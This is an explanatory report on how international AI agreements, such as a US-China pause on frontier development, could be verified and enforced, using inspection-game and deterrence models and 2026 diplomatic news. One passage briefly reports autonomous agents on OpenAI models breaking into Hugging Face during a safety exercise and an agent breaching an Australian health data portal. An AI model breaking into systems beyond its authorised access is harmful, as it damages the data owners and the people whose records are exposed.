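# Enforcing international AI commitments without routine disputes: verification, credible threats and hidden capabilities

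## What enforcement without routine disputes means, and which AI commitments exist

International commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises that governments make to each other about how they will build, test or use AI systems. The weakest are agreements to keep talking. A duty to warn another state when something goes wrong is somewhat more demanding, and the most demanding proposals would require rival countries to halt work on their most capable models at the same time. No police force can enforce any of these. If a government breaks a commitment, the consequences depend on what other governments know and how they decide to respond.

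Under many treaties, a government that thinks another has broken the rules can open a formal dispute, which here means a complaint under the treaty's own procedure rather than a quiet request for clarification. Enforcement without routine disputes means that parties comply because each expects the others to detect cheating and respond to it, so formal disputes are rare. This is hard to distinguish from a much worse situation in which disputes are also rare.

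### Two readings of silence

A treaty can go ten years without a complaint for different reasons. There may be no violations because the parties expect to be caught. Or violations may be common, but nobody is checking, or the governments that do check have decided a dispute isn't worth the trouble. An outsider who sees only the record of complaints can't tell which is the case.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a treaty works, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a treaty that works has a 90% chance of passing ten years without a complaint, and a treaty that everyone ignores has an 85% chance. After ten years without a complaint, an observer who initially thought the two cases equally likely should put the probability that the treaty works at about 51%, up from 50%.

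Better evidence of enforcement is whether inspectors actually got into the sites, whether they would have noticed a violation large enough to matter, and whether the other parties had a response ready and would have wanted to use it. Requests for clarification are also informative, because if governments regularly query odd readings and get satisfactory replies, somebody is at least checking them.

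### From a rule to a response

Enforcement needs four steps, and a treaty can fail at any of them. The first is a rule precise enough for people to recognise a breach. The second is verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. Then somebody has to conclude that the evidence shows a violation rather than an accident or a misreading. The last step, which is enforcement in the strict sense, is what the other parties do or threaten to do in response to a violation.

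Suppose two countries agree to report every AI data centre above a certain size. Satellite images then show a large building with heavy power lines at an unreported site in one of them. The images are part of verification, but they aren't conclusive, since the building could be a metal smelter. If the other government concludes after inquiries that the building is a hidden data centre, it still has to choose between protesting, imposing sanctions, resuming its own AI programme and doing nothing.

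Arms controllers drew similar distinctions during the Cold War. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a paused AI race, cites a 1989 US government assessment on verifying START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment separated collecting information from the questions of whether a given piece of cheating would be strategically significant and whether countermeasures would be available in time. A real violation may be too small to justify a response, so a government that finds one may sensibly say nothing.

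Timing matters at least as much. The response window is the time between the start of a secret advance (forbidden AI development that continues while a state appears to comply) and the point after which a response would come too late. A monitoring system that found every violation, but only a year after the window closed, would not deter anyone.

### Why a state that prefers restraint may still cheat

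Each country in a two-sided agreement faces four possible outcomes. Both sides may comply, which is worth C to the country. It may cheat undetected while its rival complies, which is worth T. Both may race openly, which is worth R. Or it may comply while its rival cheats, which is worth S. Gan assumes that governments rank T first, then C, R and S.

The ranking depends on three things: the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, the share of strategic control a country ends up with, and what it spends on development. Mutual restraint ranks above an open race because it lowers both risk and cost without changing how control is divided. Successful cheating ranks above mutual restraint because the cheater gains all of the control, which under these assumptions outweighs the added danger and expense.

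If its rival complies, a government does better by cheating than by complying, since T exceeds C. If its rival cheats, the government does better by racing than by waiting, since R exceeds S. Advancing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and two governments that both reason this way end up in the open race, which each likes less than mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if a government sincerely declares that it wants a pause, the declaration gives its rival no reason to relax.

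The same ranking also suggests a remedy. A country that discovers its rival has cheated can keep waiting and receive S, or resume development and receive R. Because R is higher, it would want to resume. This makes its threat to resume a credible threat, meaning one that the party making it would still want to carry out after finding a violation. The next section uses game theory to examine how likely detection must be for such a threat to deter both sides from cheating.

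All this depends on an assumed ranking of outcomes. Gan says plainly that no evidence guides the model's values for survival and control. A government that thought a secret lead almost as dangerous as an open race might put C above T, and then it would have no temptation to cheat. One that thought the danger exaggerated might put R above C and refuse to sign anything. A government might also fear a race so much that it would rather fall behind than resume. For that government S exceeds R, so its threat to resume is not credible, and a rival that understood this could cheat without fear. The belief that racing is very dangerous therefore makes a pause attractive but, if strong enough, can also weaken the threat that protects the pause.

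### Why most proposals would count compute

Compute is shorthand for the AI chips and data centres on which developers train and run their models. Gan treats it as the main input of a leading AI laboratory, and it is also the input that outsiders have the best chance of observing. A large data centre occupies land and draws a great deal of electricity, whereas an engineer can copy a trained model as a file or memorise a training method. Governments can also compare numbers of chips more easily than they can compare "capability".

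Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, shows how this would look. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 once AI systems match top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and training runs happen only inside audited clusters. Both sides also make their research transparent.

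But an accurate count of chips doesn't show what a country is doing with them, because the same chips can serve paying customers, support safety research or train a stronger model. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Inspectors who counted only the chips on Chinese soil would miss that rented capacity.

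Domestic production is a further gap, because export records don't cover chips that never crossed a border. "You have to understand, China makes chips too," President Donald Trump told reporters that month, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If a party doesn't report such chips to the treaty's inspectors, they are undeclared compute, a term that also covers unreported data centres.

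### What a rival can hide

Concealment is several problems, because a government worried about its rival wants to know at least three things, and the rival could hide any of them while being open about the rest.

One question is whether the rival is breaking the rules at all, for example through a secret training run or an unreported data centre. Verification mostly addresses this question.

Another question is how strong the rival already is. A state might comply fully and still have a far better model than anyone suspects, for example because it finished training the day before a pause began. Concealed capability means AI models, compute or know-how that a state has and its rivals do not know about, whether or not it breaches a treaty.

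The remaining unknown is how soon the rival could break out, meaning reach a decisive position if it abandoned the agreement tomorrow. Two scenarios in Gan's model show how this differs from current strength. In both, the weaker country is six months behind. In the baseline, it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If it has the leader's compute, it catches up in 4.4 months. These figures come from an illustrative calibration and are not estimates for real countries, but they show why a government could know exactly how good its rival's models are today and still badly misjudge how much time it would have to respond.

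### The Council of Europe convention

There appears to be no treaty in force between major powers that both limits AI development and provides for verification. The most formal existing instrument is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a European human rights organisation, separate from the European Union, and states outside Europe can join the convention.

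It deals with how AI systems affect people's rights, especially when public authorities use them. It sets no limit on compute or model capability. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, so it doesn't cover most of what a strategic rival would worry about.

The parties meet in a Conference of the Parties. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each must report on how it applies the convention. Parties are to settle disagreements over its interpretation or application by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the Conference. The convention creates no international inspectorate or penalties. It does require each party to set up oversight at home, but that involves a government supervising its own agencies rather than states checking on one another. If ten years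 pass without a dispute under these clauses, it will be hard to tell whether the parties complied, because the main evidence will be what they chose to report about themselves.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have a dialogue on AI rather than a treaty. Their officials held the first dialogue in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, then met in Washington and agreed to continue it.

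The two governments described the result in nearly the same words. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry described a "China-US AI Dialogue" on the same subjects and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

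The only visible difference between the two governments' accounts is over vocabulary. Washington said that both sides had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* took as neither confirming nor denying the American account. The difference is small, but governments could also give different accounts of a threshold they had agreed on.

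The two governments have announced no verification or penalties for either the dialogue or the channel. There is also little to verify because, as Berkowitz noted, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told the US-funded broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff.

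A channel like this mainly guards against misunderstanding. In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche wrote in a commentary quoted by The Straits Times that if agents from one power got into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A working channel could help them do so. Governments could also use it to make the private requests for clarification that a future treaty would depend on, though the announcement does not oblige anyone to answer them truthfully.

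### What followed in November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

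VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this promise, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides have yet to say which operations are "major" or how much human participation is enough. Even if they settled those terms, verification would be harder than for a limit on compute, because inspectors would have nothing to count when checking who makes a decision inside a military command.

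Trump also announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing, KJZZ reported. A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the summit. One Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Beijing had aimed throughout to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had told AFP before the meeting that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

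The dialogue is separate from the summit. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said that both sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November, with preparations running through the trade talks. Three days before the session, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Whether it took place, and what it produced, is unconfirmed.

The likely agenda of the November US-China AI dialogue is better known. In October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, drew on conversations with people close to the negotiations to list what the two sides still had to work out: a shared definition of a major risk; which incidents a government must report, how fast and with what information; and what should follow if it fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would be a first piece of enforcement between the two powers, but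 so far they appear in this commentary and not in either government's text.

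## Game theory: when an unused threat is enough to keep a treaty

A consequence deters a government only if the government expects to suffer it. The minimum probability needed to deter it depends on what it would gain by cheating and what it would lose if the other side responded, and can be calculated with a few assumptions.

To show that compliance with a treaty is stable, analysts have to work out what a party would get by violating it. Avenhaus (2004) makes this point in *Applications of Inspection Games*, in reply to the objection, sometimes raised by officials, that such calculations treat every signatory as a likely cheat. The calculation tests whether compliance is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone.

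### The threshold

Suppose a government is deciding whether to start a secret advance while its rival complies. The detection probability, q, is the chance that the rival finds the violation while a response can still undo the gain. The response probability, k, is the chance that the rival responds after finding it. The cheater ends up in an open race, worth R, only if both happen, which has probability qk. Otherwise it gets T, the value of successful cheating, even if the rival finds the violation but does nothing.

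Compliance is worth C for certain, so it pays when

C ≥ qk·R + (1 − qk)·T

which rearranges to

qk ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With Gan's illustrative values of C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0, the threshold is 0.7 divided by 2.2, or 0.318. Compared with complying, a cheater gains 0.7 by succeeding and loses 1.5 by ending up in the race. Because the loss is about twice the gain, about a one-in-three chance of failure is enough to deter cheating.

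The detection probability that this requires rises quickly as the response becomes less certain:

| Chance that a found violation gets a response (k) | Detection probability needed (q) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 32% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 40% | 80% |
| 25% | no detection probability is enough |

When k is below 0.318, even perfect monitoring doesn't deter cheating, because the cheater knows that its rival will find out but probably won't punish it.

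Monitoring at the threshold is enough to deter cheating, but not to catch it reliably. Gan points out that a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. A government that can't accept that risk from its rival needs much better detection than deterrence alone requires. It also needs a margin for misjudging the rival, because if the rival's leaders privately value a secret lead at 5 rather than 3.2, the threshold is 63%.

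Avenhaus derives the same condition for arms control in general. He sets the value of compliance at zero, the gain from undetected cheating at d and the loss from detected cheating at b. A state then complies if the chance that inspectors miss a violation is below b/(b + d). With d = 0.7 and b = 1.5, this threshold is 68%, so the chance of detection must be above the same 32%.

Discoveries made after the response window closes don't count towards q. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a 2001 paper on inspection theory, calls the longest acceptable delay the "critical time".

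Aarne and Petrie (2025) study AI chips with built-in devices for proving what the chips have done. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, they model how confident a state would have to be of winning an AI race before it broke an agreement. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of either losing the race or a catastrophe at 0. Cooperation is then stable if the value of winning, times the chance that the race avoids catastrophe, times the first defector's chance of winning, is less than 1. If a win is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the defector would need a better than 74% chance of winning. Fast detection makes such odds unlikely because the rival soon joins the race.

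This result is sensitive to the value of winning, and the limit falls to 56% if a win is worth 2. Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes defection somewhat more tempting than their calculations suggest. They also assume that the other side abandons the agreement whenever it detects a defection, so k is always 100% in their model.

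Meeting such a threshold makes compliance stable but doesn't guarantee that governments will comply. If each government expects the other to cheat, racing is still its best reply, and Gan shows that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both have accepted the agreement. The same treaty with the same inspectors could therefore hold or collapse depending on what the parties initially expect of each other.

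### After detection

In 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what happens once inspectors have found a violation. Arms controllers at the time were mostly occupied with the technical problem of spotting hidden weapons and tests. His article, *After Detection—What?*, argued that a would-be violator also weighs what others will do about a discovery, and that they may do very little. The evidence may be disputed, a response may be expensive, and leaders who staked their reputations on the treaty may not want to admit that it has failed. In terms of the threshold, Iklé worried that governments spend heavily on q and take k for granted.

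Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that by the time a violation comes to light, deterrence has already failed, and responding may no longer be worthwhile. A government can make its threat to respond credible by limiting its own later choices, for example by passing a law that automatically lifts its restrictions on AI development after a finding of a violation, or by threatening something it would want to do anyway.

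Resuming AI development is such a threat as long as R exceeds S, but the margin isn't large in Gan's example. Resuming recovers 1.2 in strategic value but adds 0.8 in expense and risk. The example puts the chance of catastrophe in an open race at 40%. If a government believed the chance was above about 53%, and nothing else changed, it would prefer to keep waiting.

Even a government that is willing to respond to a violation may be persuaded not to. After it discovers the cheating, both sides would rather return to mutual compliance, worth 2.5 to each, than race, which is worth 1.0. The cheater can apologise, close the secret site and offer concessions. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a defector could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. Such a settlement would be sensible after a violation, but it weakens deterrence if governments expect it beforehand. A cheater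 that can always return to 2.5 after discovery risks nothing, because its worst outcome is the 2.5 it would have had by complying.

A settlement therefore has to leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied. In the example, with a 50% chance of discovery, the settlement can be worth no more than 1.8 to the cheater. The penalty could be lost chips or a longer pause for the cheater alone, as long as it brings the settlement's value to the cheater down to 1.8 or less.

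### Punishment when the parties meet again and again

So far we have treated cheating as a single gamble. Many treaties run for years, and each party decides again every period whether to comply. The natural threat is then to withhold future cooperation.

In the simplest version, both sides comply until one of them cheats, the other always notices after one period, and they race forever after. C, T and R are now payoffs per period, and a party values next period's payoff at δ times the same payoff today. A cheater gets T once and R from then on. Compliance is better when

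δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

which is the same ratio as before, 0.318. Here the weight of the future does the work that the chance of a response did in the single gamble.

The two can also be combined. If a cheater faces a chance qk in each period that its rival finds the violation and responds, compliance pays when

δ·qk / (1 − δ) ≥ (T − C) / (C − R).

The right-hand side is 0.47 in the example. A government that values the next period at 95% of the current one needs to face only a 2.5% chance per period, because a permanent race is such a heavy loss. If it values the next period at half of the current one, it needs to face a 47% chance.

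The 2.5% calculation assumes that there is always a next period in which to punish a cheater, so it is not a reason for optimism about an AI pause. If a successful secret advance gave the cheater a decisive lead, the cheater would have little to fear from later periods, and the 32% threshold for the single gamble would be the better guide. The repeated game fits duties such as incident reporting more closely, since a government that hides one incident still needs its rival's cooperation over the next.

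A permanent race is also a more severe punishment than most cases need. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, point out that a punishment only has to hurt the violator at least as much as it could have gained from the violation. The punishment needn't resemble the offence or match the harm done to the victim. In the example, with δ at 95% and a 20% chance per period of discovery and response, racing for two periods wouldn't deter a violation, but racing for three would. Both sides could then return to compliance.

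In the 1980s, the economist Dilip Abreu worked out how severe a punishment can be while the players are still willing to carry it out. It can be worse for the offender than ordinary non-cooperation for a time, provided that cooperation resumes afterwards and that anyone who fails to help punish the offender is punished next. This last condition matters most in treaties with many members, because sanctions also harm the countries that impose them, and each would prefer that the others impose them instead.

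James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that governments that care about the future are easier to hold to an agreement but also bargain harder over its terms, because they expect to live with those terms for a long time. A treaty that would be easy to enforce may therefore take years to negotiate.

### False alarms

None of this accounts for the mistakes inspectors will sometimes make. They may wrongly find that a compliant party has violated the treaty, and such false alarms change how a successful treaty should look to outsiders.

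Edward Green and Robert Porter studied the problem for cartels in 1984. In their model, firms agree to restrict output but can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak. To deter cheating, the firms start a temporary price war whenever the price falls low enough. This makes cheating unprofitable, so no firm cheats, but price wars still break out when demand is weak enough.

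The firms could work out that nobody had cheated, because nobody had a reason to, but they would still have to fight the price war. If they ignored a low price because they were sure everyone had been honest, cheating would become profitable the next time.

A treaty on AI would face the same problem if inspectors relied on ambiguous signs such as power use or chip shipments. Suppose the monitoring system has a 1% chance each month of wrongly accusing a compliant party. The chance of at least one false alarm is 30% over a 36-month pause and 45% over five years, the length of the pause in Plan A. If two parties each run the 1% risk independently, the chance over 36 months rises to 52%.

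False alarms also make compliance worth less, which raises the threshold. If a single false alarm over the 36 months were enough to set off an open race, complying would be worth about 2.04 on average instead of 2.5, and deterring cheating would require a 53% chance of discovery and response, up from 32%. If the parties instead settled most alarms through quiet requests for clarification, so that a false alarm reduced the accused party's payoff by 0.3 rather than 1.5, the threshold would be only 36%. For simplicity, both thresholds ignore when in the pause the alarm occurs. The difference between them is a strong practical reason to have a clarification procedure and to try it before any response.

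More inspection isn't always better. Avenhaus considers a facility that gets one thorough inspection at the end of each year, with quicker and less reliable ones in between. If the penalty for a violation exceeds anything the violator could gain over the whole year, the final inspection is enough to deter violations, and the interim ones only add false alarms. In an AI pause, though, a final inspection could easily come too late to respond to a violation, so interim inspections would be hard to avoid.

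A long period without any alarms also starts to look suspicious. With a false-alarm rate of 1% a month, a working system has only about a 30% chance of producing no alarms in ten years, even if everybody complies, whereas a system whose data nobody reads will never produce any.

### Why some cheating persists in the inspection game

Inspectors also have incentives, which Avenhaus illustrates with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. If every passenger paid, the checks would catch nobody and the operator would be tempted to stop them, but then passengers would stop paying. In the model, the share of fare dodgers settles at the level where fines just cover the cost of checking.

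The same circle appears in arms control. Suppose a country can either inspect its rival's suspicious site or leave it alone, and that an inspection always finds any violation, which always leads to a response. The rival's payoffs are the same as before. The inspecting country's payoffs are invented for this example: −1 for inspecting an innocent site, because of the money and friction involved, −4 for a violation it finds, and −10 for one it misses.

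| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | inspector −1, rival 2.5 | inspector −4, rival 1.0 |
| Don't inspect | inspector 0, rival 2.5 | inspector −10, rival 3.2 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the rival always complies, the inspector would rather save the cost of inspecting. If the inspector never inspects, the rival would rather cheat. The inspector would then rather inspect, which makes the rival prefer to comply, and the cycle repeats.

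In the only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. The inspector inspects just often enough that the rival gets the same payoff from cheating as from complying. If p is the inspection rate, then 2.5 = 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), so p is 0.318. The rival cheats just often enough that the inspector gets the same payoff from inspecting as from staying at home. If x is the cheating rate, then −1(1 − x) − 4x = −10x, so x is 1/7, or about 14%.

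So the threat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Harsher punishment wouldn't reduce it further. If the rival's payoff after discovery fell from 1.0 to 0, the inspector would inspect less, 22% of the time, and the rival would still cheat 14% of the time. Making inspections less burdensome, however, would reduce cheating. If inspecting an innocent site lowered the inspector's payoff by 0.5 instead of 1, cheating would fall to about 8%.

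The cheating persists because the inspector decides each time whether an inspection is worth the trouble. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), a survey that later became a handbook chapter, describes the remedy as "inspector leadership", in which the inspector announces its strategy in advance and commits to following it.

In the example, the inspector could announce that it will inspect 32% of the time and let a random draw decide when. The rival then can't reduce inspections by behaving well. It is indifferent between complying and cheating at an inspection rate of 31.8%, and prefers to comply at any higher rate. The violations stop, so the inspecting country's average loss falls from 1.43 to 0.32, although it inspects about as often as before. The rival is no worse off. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) proves this result for a general two-by-two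 game of this kind and credits the idea to work by Michael Maschler in 1966.

The commitment has to be real, since an inspector facing a fully compliant rival still has a reason to skip the next visit. An announcement by a single government might not convince anyone. Von Stengel suggests choosing visits by lot, using a device whose odds both sides can verify. A treaty could help by giving an independent inspectorate a fixed budget and a duty to carry out every visit drawn.

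A fixed number of inspections is less safe than a fixed rate, because the inspected party can count them and know when they have run out. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side complies while any inspections remain, then violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it wanted to commit. The inspector therefore has to keep inspections in reserve. With one inspection in twelve months, and a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, the best schedule gives each of the first eleven months a 1 in 13 chance of inspection and the last month a 2 in 13 chance. Von Stengel mentions an agreed overall frequency as an alternative to a quota, which would avoid leaving an unguarded period at the end.

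False alarms make it harder for the inspector to carry out its threat to inspect, because each inspection of a compliant party might embarrass both sides. In Avenhaus's model, this alone rules out full compliance if the inspector can decide each time whether to verify. Full compliance becomes possible again if the inspector always verifies and announces in advance how sensitive its test will be. A more sensitive test misses fewer violations but accuses more innocent parties. The best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate at which the other side still prefers to comply. This rate is above zero, because a test that never accused anyone wrongly would be too lax to deter violations. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the approach to repeated inspections and again finds that announcing the procedure leads to legal behaviour under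 reasonable assumptions.

### Does good compliance show that enforcement is unnecessary?

In the early 1990s a group of scholars studied the record of international treaties and concluded that punishment had little to do with their success. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), traced most breaches to ambiguous treaty language, to governments that lacked the capacity to keep their promises, and to social or economic changes outside anyone's control. On this view, deliberate cheating is rare, and the parties should resolve breaches together through consultation, technical and financial help, and openness about what each is doing.

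They also thought that retaliation could do harm, by starting a long exchange of reprisals over a minor breach or by alienating a country whose help the others would need later. And they argued that openness can deter cheating without sanctions, because a government that expects to be discovered expects to gain less from cheating.

Downs and colleagues accepted that governments mostly complied with their treaties but disputed what others concluded from this. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break often. A good record may therefore mean only that the treaties required little. Downs and colleagues compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes, since an orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play almost perfectly if it switches to easier music.

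They argue that the enforcement a treaty needs depends on its "depth", meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate this with a repeated game in which two countries start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat to return to the old tariffs for only two periods is enough to support a cut of 5%. If the countries value each period at 95% of the one before, even a threat to return to the old tariffs permanently can't support a cut of more than about 37%, however reliably they detect cheating.

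They acknowledge that their measure of depth is hard to apply to real treaties, because nobody can observe what governments would have done without a treaty. The tariff figures come from a model rather than from trade data. But the argument that governments select the treaties they can keep doesn't depend on those figures, and it seriously weakens any claim that high compliance proves enforcement doesn't matter.

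For AI, it makes sense to apply the two accounts to different commitments. A duty to report incidents may be shallow. If hiding an incident were worth 2.6 to a government and reporting it honestly 2.5, with R still at 1.0, the threshold would be about 6%. Most failures to report would then probably come from confusion about what counts as an incident, or from companies that hadn't told their own government. Clearer definitions and technical help would do more good than threats in those cases.

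A pause in frontier development is a much deeper commitment, because it requires governments to give up something they badly want. The managerial remedies would still be useful, since an ambiguous compute limit would cause false alarms among parties trying to comply. But openness alone is a weak deterrent, because a government whose rivals discover its secret training run still has the trained model unless somebody acts.

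## A solved model of an AI pause between two rivals

The threshold in the previous section took the chance of detection as given. Governments would have to pay for the inspectors, satellites and audits that make detection likely, and they might refuse to spend enough to deter cheating. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* adds this cost to the game. The response window also shrinks as the pause goes on, so two countries may be able to afford an agreement in its first year but not in its second.

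The model has a leader and a follower, with the follower six months behind when a 36-month pause begins. Both stop work on more capable AI but continue safety research.

### The order of moves

The game covers the decisions that follow one public review of the agreement:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, the same for both countries.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. A refusal leads to an open race.
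3. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance.
4. Each country chooses to pause or to advance in secret, without seeing the other's choice.
5. If only one of them advances, the monitoring may produce a finding, which is public and always true.
6. If the finding arrives within the response window, the country that complied either restarts its own programme or keeps waiting.

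Gan solves the game from the last move backwards. A country tempted to cheat at step 4 works out what its rival would do at step 6, and both countries consider this before they agree to pay at step 3.

In the model, a country that starts a secret advance can't stop it, so the rivals can't settle after discovery as described in the previous section. This makes deterrence look somewhat stronger than it might be between real governments.

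### Where the four payoffs come from

Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. If both pause or both develop AI, each can expect half of the control. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. A country's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the combined value of survival and its expected share of control, minus its costs.

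| Outcome for the country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value it would then hold | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 90% | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and gets no response (T) | 80% | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 60% | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances (S) | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher under a pause than in a race, with 0.9 of the difference coming from lower risk and 0.6 from lower spending. Each would therefore pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, because at any higher price it would rather race.

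### When restarting pays

In the previous section, the gain from restarting was 1.2 and the loss was 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible. The gain is the value of half the control, which is 2, times the 60% chance of surviving to use it. The loss is an extra 0.6 spent on development, plus 0.2 for the 20 percentage points of added risk to the country's own survival.

The result depends heavily on how much full control is worth. With the other numbers unchanged, restarting stops being worthwhile if that value is below about 2.7, but a secret advance remains tempting until it falls to 2. Between 2 and 2.7, governments would want to cheat and wouldn't want to restart in response to cheating, so no amount of monitoring would deter them.

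### Two limits on monitoring

Gan measures monitoring by how many findings it would produce per month while one side is cheating. If that rate is m and the response window is w months, the chance of at least one timely finding is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops paying when this chance reaches the 32% threshold from the previous section, which requires

m ≥ 0.383 / w

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5, the gain from cheating over racing divided by the gain from pausing over racing. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so m has to be at least 0.0319. At that rate a cheater would go about 31 months on average before discovery, which is why a secret advance still succeeds 68% of the time.

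Each unit of m lowers each country's payoff by 27. A country can give up at most 1.5 before a race becomes the better option, so the upper limit on m is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. At the start of the pause, this is above the lower limit. Both countries prefer the lowest level of monitoring that works. This reduces each one's payoff by 0.86, leaving 1.64, well above the 1.0 it would get from a race.

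The pause isn't worth enough to either country to justify much more monitoring than deterrence requires, though. If each spent the full 1.5 that the pause is worth to it, the chance of timely detection would rise to only 49%. Raising it to 90% would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times as much. A government that insisted on being fairly sure of catching its rival would therefore find no agreement worth signing at the assumed monitoring price of 27. That price is an assumption like the rest, so real monitoring could be far cheaper.

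### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, both countries keep adding chips and data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its speed, so what Gan calls research capacity doubles every 12 months.

The effect is easiest to see with a rival that relies only on its own research and would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead if it cheated from the start of the pause. Over those months its research capacity would rise from 1 to 2. Under steady exponential growth, the research it completes is proportional to the rise in capacity, so the lead requires a rise of 1. If the rival waits until month 12 to cheat, its capacity starts at 2 and only has to reach 3, which takes 7.0 months. If it waits until month 24, its capacity has to go from 4 to 5, which takes 3.9 months. An outsider comparing the two countries' models would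 see no change while the rival waits.

The follower in the main example also copies. Each month it closes 10.6% of the remaining gap by learning from the leader's work, and this accounts for 81% of its progress at first. Extra chips don't speed up copying in the model, so this follower's window shrinks more slowly:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
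|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The two limits on monitoring meet at month 18.9, when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for the monitoring that deterrence requires. At month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating is still possible in principle, but it would leave each country with 0.70, less than it would get from a race.

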